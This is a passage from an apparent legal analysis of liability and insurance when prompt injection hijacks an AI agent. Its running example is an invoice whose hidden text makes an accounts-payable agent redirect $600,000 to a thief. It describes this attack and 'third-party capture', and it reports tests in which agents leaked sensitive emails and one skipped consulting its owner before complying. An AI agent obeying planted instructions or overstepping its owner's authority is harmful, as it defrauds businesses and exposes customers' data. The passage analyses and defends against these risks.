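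The lack of a tort is a bigger problem. In ordinary vicarious liability, the employer pays for a wrong that the employee committed. Lior quotes a District of Columbia decision, *Convit v. Wilson*, under which the employer's liability is limited to the employee's. A program has no legal duties to breach, so on a strict reading neither it nor its employer is liable.

Lior accepts this argument and concludes that, since the AI agent cannot be liable, the principal's liability is technically primary instead of vicarious. But this gives up vicarious liability, the doctrine that the analogy was meant to extend to AI agents. The result is a proposal for strict liability, which a legislature could adopt but a court might be reluctant to invent. Lior also warns that the label can affect insurance, citing an English textbook under which a principal can insure against vicarious liability but not against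 primary liability for an agent's attributed acts. That seems too broad, since many liability policies cover a company's own negligence. Still, an insurer could dispute a claim under a policy that refers only to the acts of employees.

Ayres and Balkin recommend avoiding the search for a guilty mind by either presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or measuring its behaviour against an objective standard such as reasonable care. The law already applies objective standards to people. For example, a driver who did their best is still negligent if a reasonable driver would have braked. In their view, the usual reason for considering what a defendant actually thought is to protect human freedom, which a program doesn't have.

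Holding an AI program to an objective standard removes the problem of intention, but not the problem of duty. Ayres and Balkin recognise that the program is not the responsible party, so the standard applies to the people and companies behind it. When they apply their theory to a model that invents crimes and attributes them to a real person, they compare the model to a defectively designed product and reject the comparison with a careless journalist. Their principle that AI should not lower anyone's duty of care supports treating the deployer like an employer, but their example suggests that responsibility lies with the developer.

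O'Keefe et al. (2025) propose changing the law to impose legal duties directly on AI agents, which would allow an agent to commit the legal wrong that is otherwise missing. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that courts can attribute an AI system's conduct to the people behind it, and sometimes treat that conduct as intentional, without making the system a legal person. German law already avoids part of the difficulty. Under section 831 of the German Civil Code, an employer is liable when a helper unlawfully harms someone, even if the helper was not at fault, unless the employer shows that it took proper care in choosing and supervising the helper. But the section assumes a human helper, and German tort law gives limited protection against purely financial loss.

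### Who the employer would be

An AI agent takes instructions from its developer, its deployer and its user, whereas a clerk normally has one employer. The developer also trained the model that processes those instructions. Lior considers two tests for identifying the principal. Under the first, taken from Israel's agency statute, the principal is whoever sent the agent on its task. Under the second, based on the American Restatement, it is whoever controls the agent. Lior prefers the control test, and expects control to lie mostly with designers and manufacturers while a technology is new and to move towards owners and operators as use spreads.

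In the invoice case, the first approach clearly points to the distributor. Control is harder to assign because the distributor and the developer each had some. The distributor let the agent change bank details and release payments without approval. The developer decided how the model was trained to handle instructions in outside text, and the distributor could not inspect or change that training.

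Lior treats a hacker who takes control of an AI system and causes harm as its temporary principal. Lior would nevertheless place liability on the designer, programmer or manufacturer, on the grounds that hackers are hard to find and owners and operators can do little to prevent hacking. A deployer facing a claim from its clients could therefore use Lior's theory to argue that prompt injection is a kind of hack and the developer should pay. This means that applying one of the fullest arguments for employer-style liability requires first deciding whether the agent was a compromised system. The claim that operators can do little also fits prompt injection poorly, since the deployer chooses what the agent may read and do.

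Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, think the analogy fails altogether because control of an AI agent is divided. Agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent. An outsider can bribe or persuade a human agent but cannot directly alter the agent's reasoning, whereas text hidden in a document can change what an AI agent does without any bribe. They call this third-party capture. A captured AI agent looks like a disloyal employee, but it has no self-interest for the law to restrain. It cannot lose a job, a reputation or savings, so the threat of liability does not make it more careful.

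That last point is true, but vicarious liability also puts pressure on the employer, who can retrain the clerk, take away her access or give the job to someone else. A deployer can do the same with an AI agent. Cheong and colleagues also object that the test for scope of employment was developed around human failings such as drunkenness and private motives, which software does not have. That difference would make many cases easier, since an agent without private motives has few ways to act outside the scope of employment. Lior even says that an AI agent can never do so.

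Prompt injection is the difficult exception. When hidden text makes an accounts agent send customer records to a thief, the agent serves the thief's purpose and none of the deployer's. A human clerk tricked into sending the same records would still be acting within the scope of her employment, because she intended to serve her employer. An AI agent doesn't have the kind of intention this test assumes, so a court would have to consider something else, such as whether the agent was using powers the deployer gave it while doing a task the deployer set. That substitute seems sensible, and it would usually keep a manipulated agent within scope.

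Kolt quotes another objection from the legal scholar Matthew Oliver, that if liability depends on control, operators could avoid it by failing to control their programs. The rule on negligent supervision partly answers this, because a company that deploys an agent and ignores it may be liable for that neglect. Kolt uses agency law as a guide to what the rules for AI should cover and does not claim that it already applies. On this approach, a deployer could be liable for acts within the authority it gave the agent, and both developers and deployers could be liable for careless selection, training or oversight. Kolt would divide responsibility largely according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to remedy it.

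Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are more sceptical, treating agency law as a list of harms to avoid and looking to engineering for the solutions. They argue that the interfaces between programs, which accept only certain requests, can restrain an AI agent more firmly than penalties restrain a person. For example, a payment interface that refuses any account less than a week old would stop the theft in the invoice case, regardless of the hidden text. This is good advice for whoever builds the system, but if nobody followed it, it helps a court decide who should pay only by showing that a precaution was available.

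Lee (2025) agrees in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law currently lacks adequate tools for dealing with the additional principals behind an AI agent, but would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

### When the vendor is the legal agent

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in federal court in California, involves a different use of agency law. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. He alleges discrimination based on race, age and disability. Workday argued that it was a software supplier, not his prospective employer.

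In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed much of the case to continue. The federal statutes cover an employer's "agent" as well as the employer, and she found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated to Workday their traditional job of rejecting some applicants and advancing others. She distinguished this from supplying a simple tool such as a spreadsheet. In May 2025 she preliminarily allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action for applicants aged 40 and over. Neither ruling decided whether the software had discriminated against anyone.

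The legal agent in *Mobley* is the company that supplies the software, so it does not matter that a program is not a person. The ruling interprets anti-discrimination statutes and does not bind a court deciding who bears the loss of a stolen $600,000, but a deployer could use the same reasoning. A developer that sells a service to run a company's accounts payable resembles an outside bookkeeping firm, which owes its client care and competence when it acts as a legal agent. The distributor could then sue the developer, which has money to pay damages.

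*Agents Aren't Agents*, an earlier version of the paper by Cheong and colleagues, reaches a similar position. It argues that software cannot serve even as a subagent (a legal agent's own agent), because it cannot be personally liable and because developers' instructions override users'. The only plausible legal agent is therefore the service provider, which would take full responsibility for what the software does. The paper also explains that a deployer should not expect too much from this, because contracts can modify agency duties, and providers use their terms of service to cap liability and send disputes to arbitration.

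The argument also depends on how much the developer does. It is strongest for a managed service in which the vendor sets up the agent, chooses its permissions and monitors its payments. It is much weaker if the distributor itself connected a rented general-purpose model to the bank, because a company that only supplies the model looks less like a bookkeeper and more like Workday's description of itself.

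### Clients' money and customers' records

If the agent paid out clients' money, the clients may not need to rely on vicarious liability. A firm that holds money for clients usually promises to release it only on their instructions, or owes them fiduciary duties, which legally require it to put their interests first. These duties are the firm's own, and it still owes them when it gives the work to a clerk or a program. If the contract allows payments only on a client's genuine instructions, a payment to a thief breaches it, however convincing the invoice was. Ayres and Balkin would likewise hold a company that uses AI for fiduciary work to the highest standard of care.

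However, some contracts promise only reasonable care, and some claimants have no contract with the firm. For example, a home seller may have no agreement with the firm holding the buyer's money. People in that position would benefit from a rule that treated the AI agent as an employee. Without one, they would have to prove that the firm itself was careless, and they may also struggle to recover their losses because courts are generally reluctant to compensate purely financial loss in tort.

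The customer-records case depends more on tort. Customers may have a contract with the deployer, but it often includes few promises about security. If a human clerk emailed their records to an impostor, they could argue that the clerk was negligent and that her employer must answer for it. Cheong and colleagues describe tests by other researchers in which AI agents did much the same. Agents disclosed 124 emails with contents such as Social Security numbers and medical records after someone other than the owner made the request sound urgent. In another test, an agent recognised that it should consult its owner about an outsider's request for files, then complied without doing so. A clerk who did that would probably be called careless, but in the agent's case customers would have to show that the deployer was careless, for example in giving the agent access to every customer's file and letting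 it email anyone.

Kolt notes that agency law generally limits a principal's liability for negligent supervision to foreseeable harm, and wonders whether this limit suits AI agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The general risk of an attack is predictable, even though the exact wording may not be. Given the published warnings about prompt injection and the attempts already found, a business that connects an agent to its mailbox and bank account would struggle to convince a court that it could not have foreseen planted instructions.

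### What a reasonable agent would do

If courts judged AI agents by an objective standard, they would need something to compare them with. The Restatement requires legal agents to act with the care, competence and diligence normal for agents in similar circumstances, taking account of any special skills they have. For an AI agent that processes invoices, the obvious comparison is a competent accounts clerk.

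By that standard, an agent that obeys invisible instructions will nearly always fall short. A clerk would not have seen them, and if she had found a line telling her to ignore her procedures, she would have known that a supplier has no right to order that. If the invoice instead contains a visible notice of new bank details, an agent that believes it is more likely to meet the standard, since careful people sometimes believe such notices too.

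When a client sues the deployer, a hidden command helps the client, because obeying it is something no competent clerk would do. Under crime insurance, the same command helps the deployer, because it makes the theft look like computer fraud. A firm that has lost its clients' money may therefore argue to its insurer that the agent was hacked, while its clients argue that the agent was incompetent.

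The court could compare the agent with other AI agents instead. Cheong and colleagues object that AI agents have no professional baseline. Licensing exams, malpractice cases and professional codes have gradually established what a competent broker or surgeon does. Benchmarks rank models against each other, but they do not establish what conduct is acceptable in a particular job. The comparison also risks circularity. If most agents on the market obey a certain kind of planted text, the standard would excuse an agent for obeying it because the failure is so common.

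Under the rule on special skills, a specialised accounts-payable agent would face a higher standard than a general-purpose agent doing the same work. Kolt also argues that this higher standard, though it seems fair, could discourage wealthy developers from building specialised agents and leave the market to smaller companies that make less reliable ones.

A standard of care is useful only if someone can meet it. The model cannot reliably do so alone, so the practical requirements fall on its deployer and developer. A deployer could meet the clerk's standard by having someone confirm every change of bank details using a telephone number already on file, and by blocking payments to the new account until the change is confirmed. A developer could build that check into the product and make it difficult to switch off. If a client sued over a missing $600,000, its lawyers would do better to ask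 why neither company had taken these steps than whether the software had been careless.

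## How cover for deceived employees would treat an AI agent

Insurers sell separate "social-engineering" cover for losses that occur when an employee believes a false invoice and pays it. If the distributor's AI agent counts as such an employee, this cover would pay a small part of the $600,000. Otherwise, the distributor has to claim for computer fraud, and at least one large insurer has tightened its computer-fraud wording to exclude false invoices.

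### Why insurers separated the two covers

Crime policies traditionally covered money that a thief took, but not money that a deceived employee handed over. The Warren County Board of Supervisors' *Resolution No. 9 of 2024* (2024) reproduces a New York county's Travelers crime policy, which includes a 2009 form excluding money given up in an exchange or purchase, "whether or not fraudulent". Insurance Journal (2014) reported that Chubb had created an endorsement (an addition to a standard policy) to cover losses from employees being tricked into paying someone who poses as a vendor or client. Chubb's crime insurance manager said a typical crime policy would not cover these losses. The endorsement paid up to $250,000 per occurrence, with more available to some customers.

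Insurers also wanted to stop computer-fraud cover from paying for every fraud that involved an email. The Sixth Circuit remarked in American Tooling that Travelers could have done this by defining computer fraud more narrowly. A Travelers endorsement dated September 2019, also in the county's policy, replaces the old definition with a narrower one and adds social-engineering cover. A company that accepts the endorsement gains this small cover but loses the broad wording under which American Tooling won its case.

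The gap between the limits is often large. Mississippi Silicon, a manufacturer that lost money to someone posing as a supplier, had $100,000 of cover for social-engineering fraud and $1 million for computer transfer fraud, according to Big I, an association of insurance agents. Insurers probably keep the limit for social-engineering fraud low because these frauds are common and a policyholder can prevent many of them with a telephone call, which it has more reason to make if it bears most of the loss.

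### A $593,555 loss and a $100,000 limit

The clearest decision on the boundary is *SJ Computers, LLC v. Travelers Casualty and Surety Company of America*, from the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota in 2022. In March 2021 a thief posing as an existing vendor emailed SJ Computers' purchasing manager false invoices with new bank details. The thief then hacked the manager's email account and forwarded the invoices to the chief executive, who called the vendor to check the new details and left a voicemail. When the vendor had not replied by the payment deadline, the chief executive wired $593,555 to the thief.

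SJ Computers first claimed only for social-engineering fraud, which its policy covered up to $100,000. It changed its claim after noticing that its limit for computer fraud was $1,000,000. Travelers paid the $100,000, and SJ Computers sued for the rest.

The policy defined social-engineering fraud as "the intentional misleading of an Employee or Authorized Person" by a human being who impersonates a vendor, client, employee or authorised person. It defined computer fraud as an intentional, unauthorised and fraudulent "entry or change of data or computer instructions" made "directly into a Computer System". That definition excluded entries that an employee made in reliance on a fraudulent instruction. No loss could fall under both covers.

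Another clause, Exclusion H, removed cover for loss from fraudulent documents or instructions "used as source documentation to enter Electronic Data or send instructions". The exclusion applied to computer fraud but not to social-engineering fraud.

SJ Computers argued that it had suffered two frauds, and that the first, the hacking of the email account, was computer fraud. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz doubted that the company could split a single scheme in two. Even if it could, he wrote, it had lost nothing when the thief sent the emails. The chief executive might still have asked the purchasing manager about them, or waited for the vendor to call back. The judge held that Exclusion H would defeat the claim anyway, and dismissed the case. The hack did not help the policyholder, because a deceived person made the payment.

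### The $600,000 invoice under the same policy

Suppose the distributor has SJ Computers' policy, and ignore deductibles. The thief's invoice could then produce three very different payments.

| What the court decides | What the policy pays |
| --- | --- |
| The agent is an Employee or Authorized Person, and the thief misled it | $100,000 |
| The thief misled no employee, and the planted text was an unauthorised entry directly into a computer system | $600,000 |
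| The thief misled no employee, but the agent used the invoice as source documentation | Nothing |

The $100,000 outcome has the least support in the text. The endorsement in the county's policy matches the wording Judge Schiltz quoted, and that policy includes the full definitions. An Employee is a "natural person", usually one the company pays and has the right to direct. The distributor directs its agent, but the agent is not human. An "Authorized Person" must be a director, trustee, sole proprietor, partner, manager or member of a limited liability company, or officer who owns at least 25% of the business. The company must also have authorised that person to move money or tell others to move it. The agent has authority to pay suppliers but holds none of these positions.

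Even if a court stretched these definitions, the social-engineering cover would still require the deceived employee to have relied on the thief's message "believing the material fact to be true", and it is debatable whether software believes anything. The cover also excludes loss due to the malfunction or "inadequacy of any product or service". Travelers could argue that an agent that acts on a stranger's invoice is an inadequate product. The distributor would then have to argue that its agent counts as an employee but not as a product.

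Its claim for $600,000 is stronger than SJ Computers' claim was. Someone outside the company's staff must make the fraudulent entry, and the definition includes entries made over the internet, so a thief who emails an invoice qualifies. Hidden words telling an agent to switch bank accounts are "computer instructions" in a fairly ordinary sense. The endorsement also extends "Computer System" to cloud services and software that the company rents or licenses, which would usually include an agent running on a developer's servers.

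The rule about entries made in reliance on a fraudulent instruction applies to employees, authorised persons, contractors and individuals whom the company supervises, and an AI agent is none of these. No one at the distributor had the opportunities to stop the payment that the chief executive had, so it is easier to prove that the entry caused the loss "directly".

Travelers could still argue that the open mailbox made the entry authorised, and that the agent had permission to change the supplier's record. The distributor would have a slightly stronger claim under Travelers' *CyberRisk Tech Coverage* (2020), a cyber policy with its own crime covers. Computer fraud under that policy includes a change made "directly into or within" a system, so the distributor could rely on the altered supplier record as well as the incoming email.

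Exclusion H is the main obstacle to cover, because it applies whether a person or a program used the false document. The older version did not apply in American Tooling because the treasurer had typed instructions to a bank, but the newer one includes documents used to "send instructions". The exclusion fits both steps the distributor's agent took when it copied an account number from a false invoice into a supplier's record and then instructed the bank to pay.

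The distributor could again reply that its agent obeyed the hidden text as a command and did not use it as source documentation, though this helps less with the account number. It could also argue that computer fraud expressly includes fraudulent computer instructions, so an exclusion for fraudulent instructions cannot sensibly remove all of them. Because courts read exclusions narrowly, this is a reasonable argument about a hidden command, but the distributor could hardly make it if the invoice had contained only a visible notice of new bank details.

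The policy wording therefore best supports paying nothing. The distributor has a real but weaker case for $600,000 and almost none for $100,000. This is odd because the company would have received $100,000 if a human clerk had made the same mistake. Leung and colleagues list crime and social-engineering cover among six older kinds of insurance with silent AI exposure. Here the uncertainty comes from definitions that insurers wrote with human staff in mind.

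The amounts change again if an employee approves the payment. Her approval could defeat the computer-fraud claim, as it could under the older exclusions. The distributor could then claim the $100,000 if she had received the thief's message, but if she saw only the agent's summary of the invoice, Travelers might dispute that claim too.

A firm that holds clients' money could make the same claims, since the county's policy covers property that the policyholder holds for others at its bank. But the firm would still have to show a direct loss of its own. The policy excludes loss from the disclosure of confidential information, so a deployer whose agent emailed its customer files to a thief would have to claim under its cyber policy.

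### How literally courts read these clauses

The distributor might hope that a court would avoid a result that makes so little commercial sense. Decisions from 2026 give it little encouragement.

The Office of the Special Deputy Receiver, a non-profit corporation in Illinois, manages the affairs of failed insurance companies. Hackers got into its chief financial officer's email account and used it to tell colleagues to transfer money for new investments. The staff wired nearly $7 million, and the office recovered about $3 million. Its insurance policy separately covered fraudulent entries into its computer system and fraudulent emails, but the email cover applied only to messages that appeared to come from a customer or someone acting for one. The policy excluded every other loss from a fraudulent instruction "sent to" the office by email.

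The office argued that these emails had travelled within the organisation and not to it. The Seventh Circuit called this "semantics" in June, in *Office of the Special Deputy Receiver v. Hartford Fire Insurance Company*, published on FindLaw. The judges accepted that the exclusion removed losses that the computer cover might otherwise have included. In their view, such a conflict makes a policy ambiguous only if the exclusion leaves nothing for the cover to apply to, and this cover still applied to frauds that did not depend on an emailed instruction. Travelers could defend Exclusion H in the same way, because a thief who steals a password and makes a transfer himself uses no source documentation.

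The Hartford exclusion also does not mention employees. It applies when the policyholder itself has "in good faith" transferred money in reliance on the email. An insurer could argue that a company relies on an email when its software acts on it. The insurer could then apply the exclusion to an AI agent's payment without calling the agent an employee.

Such wording can also help a policyholder. PropertyCasualty360's *Fraudulent Impersonation* (2015) quotes an endorsement to a standard American crime form that covers "your having, in good faith, transferred" money on instructions that appeared to come from a customer or vendor. If the agent's payment counts as the company's own act, the distributor could claim under this endorsement, up to the limit it had bought. The distributor would still have to explain who acted in good faith and who relied on the instructions.

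Blue Compass, a seller of recreational vehicles, received an email in the name of the company building its new sales centre. It followed the instructions in the email to change the builder's bank details and paid $1,251,068 to a thief. Its insurer, Twin City, paid $100,000 under a cover for "Deception Fraud" but refused to pay under other covers with $2 million limits, because those excluded deception fraud.

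In *Blue Compass RV, L.L.C. v. Twin City Fire Insurance Company* (2026), an unpublished decision of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, deception fraud required an impostor to pose as one of several business contacts, including a vendor of goods or services. Blue Compass argued that a builder sells a building, not a service, and cited dictionary definitions. The judges conceded that some of the definitions helped the company but held that the ordinary meaning of "services" includes construction work. The company recovered about 8% of its loss.

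A literal reading of the same policy could favour a company that uses an AI agent. The policy defines deception fraud as intentionally misleading "a person", and software is not a person in ordinary usage. If the thief misled only software, there would be no deception fraud, and the exclusion that limited Blue Compass to $100,000 would not apply. The distributor would still have to meet the terms of one of the larger covers.

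In *Gore, Kilpatrick & Dambrino, PLLC v. Spinnaker Insurance Company* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi, 2026), a law firm lost money to a fake client. A man calling himself David Casteel hired the firm to collect a debt for a machinery company. The firm received an official check for $158,850, apparently from the debtor, and wired $158,425 to the supposed client. The check then came back unpaid. The real David Casteel had never dealt with the firm.

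The firm's social-engineering cover applied only if the impostor posed as someone who already did business with the firm. The judge held that the real Casteel was not a client, so pretending to be him did not count. She also rejected the argument that the impostor had become a client by signing the fee agreement, because he could not be both the client and someone impersonating the client. The firm recovered nothing, although most people would call what happened to it social engineering.

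The distributor would pass this test, because the thief used a regular supplier's name. But the clause also required an "employee's good faith reliance" on the emailed instruction, which the distributor would struggle to show. The judge had no reason to consider what "employee" meant, but a court that insists on a real existing client is unlikely to accept a program as an employee merely because it does an employee's work.

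### Trying to insure an agent as an employee

Insurers sometimes describe agents in terms their policies reserve for people. In a guide for risk managers, Chubb writes that AI systems "increasingly function as if they were a delegated employee or agent". Chubb is explaining why a business may be responsible for what its AI produces, and it does not follow that the AI is an employee under a crime policy. Chubb separately suggests that buyers ask whether low limits, such as those for social engineering, could restrict claims involving AI. Buyers whose policies have wording like that of Travelers should also ask whether the social-engineering cover applies to an agent at all.

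*Who covers AI business blunders?*, an AFP report in The Star, describes a commercial property firm that tried to have its AI agent covered as a regular employee and had to use a special policy instead. The story comes from Phil Dawson of Armilla, an insurer that specialises in AI cover and so benefits from the idea that ordinary policies are inadequate. The report does not identify the firm, the policy it wanted to extend or the reason the attempt failed.

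Employee-dishonesty cover, the part of a crime policy that pays when staff steal, would have given the firm little protection against manipulation. The version in the county's policy covers theft or forgery by an employee, acting alone or with others, and defines theft as an "intentional unlawful taking" of the policyholder's money. A clerk who pays a false invoice in good faith has not stolen anything, so the cover would not apply to her either. The outsider did steal, but he is not an employee. The agent did not collude with him in any ordinary sense, because hidden text that redirects a program is not an agreement to steal.

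Adding the agent to the definition of "Employee" would be more useful under the social-engineering cover. It would remove the main obstacle to the $100,000 payment, though the insurer would also have to address the requirement of belief and the exclusion for inadequate products. But the distributor would lose its argument for $600,000, because the agent's entries would become an employee's entries made in reliance on a fraudulent instruction. Leaving legal costs aside, a certain $100,000 is worth more than that argument if the distributor's chance of winning $600,000 is below one in six. The choice is easier for thefts within the $100,000 limit, and the fake invoices that Sublime Security found in October 2026 were for around $88,000.

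## The agent as a defective product in tort

The distributor will look for someone to sue if its insurer pays little or nothing. The thief has disappeared and the agent owns nothing, but the developer has money and built the software that failed. Product liability, the part of tort law that makes sellers pay for harm from defective goods, may give the distributor a claim against the developer.

The argument for treating a manipulated agent as a defective product is strong. The developer sells software that reads and pays strangers' invoices, knowing that a stranger can use an invoice to take control of it. Only the developer can change how the model treats outside text. One weakness exposes thousands of businesses to the same trick, and the developer can spread the losses among its customers through its prices. American courts gave similar reasons when they first made manufacturers of cars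 and power tools strictly liable.

To win, the distributor must show that the agent is a product, that it was defective, and that the defect caused a kind of loss that product liability compensates. The distributor is most likely to fail on the kind of loss.

### Whether software is a product

According to McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), the prevailing theory is that software is not a product. Courts developed strict liability for objects such as cars and water heaters and have been reluctant to extend it to words and ideas. For example, a federal court in Connecticut rejected a product liability claim by a mother who alleged that the video game Mortal Kombat had inspired a player to stab her son.

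The leading case on AI is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in federal court in Florida. Sewell Setzer, who was 14, killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on the Character.AI app, and his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company. It argued that the app was a service, not a product. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims proceed. She distinguished what the chatbot had said from how the company had designed the app, which did not confirm users' ages and gave its characters human mannerisms. She held that the app was a product so far as the claims arose from defects in the app and not from the ideas expressed in it. She relied partly on a Florida case in which someone hit by a Lyft driver blamed the design of Lyft's app for distracting the driver.

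An agent that makes payments fits this reasoning better than a chatbot does. The distributor's complaint is that the software changed a bank account and released $600,000, not that it objects to the ideas in the agent's output. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* suggests that the ultimate issue in the chatbot cases may be whether the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, but a developer would struggle to present a bank transfer as protected speech. In another suicide case, Google argues that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" do not suit product liability, as summarised in Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026). That argument would help the developer more, because the agent also produces a different output for each invoice. The distributor could answer that the developer chose in advance what the software would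 do with those outputs.

*Garcia* is a limited precedent. Judge Conway was deciding whether the case could proceed if Garcia's allegations were true, and she later refused to let the defendants appeal early. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, according to Rinkerman (2026), in *Is Your AI a “Guilty Party” in Civil and Criminal Cases?*. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reads the ruling as leaving the product question open. That reading is hard to reconcile with the judge's words, though another court could decide differently. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, warns that such early wins may give claimants false hope.

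More lawsuits have followed, but they have produced little new law. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) considers *Garcia* part of a trend of courts looking at how software functions, which began with claims that social media platforms are addictive. In California, the order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) grouped suits against OpenAI so they could be managed together. Despite its title, the order does not decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

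Whether the agent counts as a product will also depend on how the developer sells it. A standard agent that thousands of businesses install in the same form looks like a product, while one that a vendor configures and monitors for a single customer looks more like a service. A claimant who argues from *Mobley v. Workday* that the vendor is the distributor's legal agent, much like an outside bookkeeping firm, therefore makes it harder to argue that the vendor's software is a product. American claimants can plead both theories, but the same facts will rarely support both equally well.

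If one company built the agent and another supplied the model, the distributor may want to sue both. Google was a defendant in *Garcia* because Character Technologies had allegedly built its app on Google's technology. Rinkerman explains that a component's supplier can be liable if the component was defective, or if the supplier took a substantial part in integrating it and the integration made the finished product defective. A model company that helped design the payment agent is therefore more likely to be liable than one that only supplied a general-purpose model.

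### A safer design

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative could have "reduced or avoided" the foreseeable risks and omitting it made the product not reasonably safe. Some states use other tests. California also lets a claimant show that the design caused the harm, and the manufacturer must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Florida's Supreme Court declined in 2015 to require proof of an alternative design, and asks whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect.

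The developer's best reply is that no known design removes the weakness. David C's warning and Ye and colleagues' experiments both support this. The developer will argue that if every competing model can be hijacked, a jury cannot call the developer's model defective for sharing the flaw.

This reply is fairly strong for the model but weak for the agent, because the Restatement's test includes designs that only reduce a risk, and an agent can be made much safer without a better model. A built-in hold on payments to newly changed accounts would have kept the money from being sent even though the hidden text fooled the model. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) proposes a similar "Reasonable Agent" standard for developers, which would include checking an agent's steps against its constraints and keeping a log that a court could examine.

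The distributor would need evidence that such a design was practical, which the developer's own history may supply. For instance, Bankr's discarded rule against obeying Grok is good evidence that such a safeguard was feasible. Repairs made after the accident are less useful because federal courts generally do not let a claimant use them to prove a defect, though the claimant can use them to show feasibility if the manufacturer disputes it.

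The developer would also say that a safeguard has drawbacks. Customers buy agents so that staff don't have to check every payment, and some would refuse a product that stopped whenever a supplier changed banks. If the developer included the safeguard but the distributor switched it off, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable developer would have let customers do that. A confirmation call seems a small burden when $600,000 is at stake on a single invoice, but an agent that handles only small refunds might be reasonable without one.

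In Florida the distributor could avoid much of this argument. An ordinary business probably does not expect its accounts software to follow instructions in a stranger's invoice, but that may change as more businesses learn about prompt injection. If the flaw becomes so well known that nobody expects software to be free of it, the product could count as less defective even though it has not improved.

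### Warnings

Even if the design was acceptable, the developer may be liable for failing to warn its customers about the danger. A claimant must also prove that the missing warning caused the harm. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son away from the app if she had known the risks, and Judge Conway held that this was enough for the claim to continue.

The distributor may find it harder to bring a failure-to-warn claim. Under the Florida law applied in *Garcia*, a claimant who already knew of the danger, or who did not read the warning it received, cannot prove that a failure to warn caused the harm. Many business customers will have received documentation that mentions prompt injection and recommends human approval for important actions. The distributor would have to argue that a general caution about "untrusted content" was not a warning that one emailed invoice could redirect a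 $600,000 payment.

A warning also does not excuse a design that the developer could reasonably have made safer. The Restatement's commentary gives priority to the safer design, because people overlook warnings. The developer's documentation could even help the distributor prove that the developer knew about the attack and could foresee it.

### The thief's part in the loss

A manufacturer can argue that a criminal, rather than its product, caused the harm. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports a recent version of this argument. Vandana Joshi, who represents the estate of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman prepare. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned.

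American courts have often accepted such arguments where a criminal turned an ordinary product into a weapon. In the 1990s, federal appeals courts rejected claims against manufacturers whose fertiliser bombers had allegedly used in New York and Oklahoma City. But under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, if the risk of a crime is what makes the defendant's conduct careless, the crime does not release the defendant, so a locksmith who fits a useless lock can still be liable when a burglar gets in.

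Prompt injection is closer to the case of the useless lock. The agent's design is dangerous because an outsider may plant text in what the agent reads, and the thief did exactly that. The law usually requires only that the general type of harm be foreseeable, and a developer should be even better able than a deployer to foresee a hidden instruction in an invoice.

Yao accepts that courts can treat failures of AI systems as foreseeable in general, but points out that this settles only whether someone owed a duty of care, not how to divide the loss between a developer that built an easily misled agent and a deployer that gave it the power to pay. Yao suggests that courts use the agent's log to find the point at which its actions departed from the task the user authorised. In the invoice case, that would be the change of bank details. Courts could identify that step from the log, but not which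 company should have prevented it.

### Why the $600,000 claim may still fail

Even if the distributor has proved everything so far, it may still lose under the economic loss rule, which generally bars tort recovery for purely financial loss from a defective product. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval Inc.* (1986), the US Supreme Court applied maritime law and held that companies operating oil tankers had no product-liability claim for repairs and lost income when the ships' defective turbines damaged only the turbines themselves. A business can protect itself against such losses by negotiating a warranty, paying more for a better one, or buying insurance. Most states have a similar rule for commercial buyers, though they differ on the exceptions.

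The usual exceptions are for injury to a person and damage to property other than the product itself. The distributor's $600,000 would probably not count as "other property", because a bank balance is a debt that the bank owes its customer, and courts applying this exception normally look for physical damage. The agent's alteration of the distributor's supplier file would probably not bring the loss within the exception either. Even if a court treated that data as property, correcting one account number would cost almost nothing, and the $600,000 loss did not result from damage to the file in the way that lost wages result from a broken leg.

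The same weakness could cause physical injury in a warehouse. If an agent schedules machinery there, hidden text in a delivery note could lead it to restart a conveyor that a visiting engineer is repairing, crushing her hand. She works for a contractor and has never dealt with the developer, but strict liability in most states protects bystanders as well as buyers. The economic loss rule would not bar her claim for medical bills and lost earnings, because they follow from a physical injury. She would still have to prove that the agent is a product and had a defect. If she succeeded, the developer could owe her substantial damages, even though it might owe nothing for losses the same defect caused in the accounts department.

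Clients whose money the agent pays away fall between these two cases. They could not negotiate with the developer, so it is harder to argue that they should have protected themselves by contract, but their loss is still purely financial. Courts split on a similar problem after thefts of payment-card data. In 2009 the First Circuit rejected negligence claims that banks had brought under Massachusetts law against the retailer TJX, because the banks' losses were financial. In 2013 the Fifth Circuit, applying New Jersey law, revived banks' negligence claims against Heartland, a payment processor, because the banks were an identifiable group that Heartland could foresee harming and might otherwise have had no remedy. Clients suing an AI developer would want the court to follow *Heartland*. They would also find it easier to sue the firm that held their money.

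Customers whose records the agent leaks have a similar difficulty. Some courts have let victims of data breaches sue for negligence over the risk of identity theft or the time they spent protecting themselves, while others have required a more concrete loss. That disagreement is no easier to resolve when the leak happens through an AI agent.

### What the contract leaves

Under the economic loss rule, the distributor must rely on its contract, which the developer probably wrote. Software companies usually promise little about how their products will perform, exclude liability for indirect losses, and cap liability for other losses. A common cap is the total the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A distributor that pays $2,000 a month for its agent could then recover no more than $24,000, or 4% of its loss.

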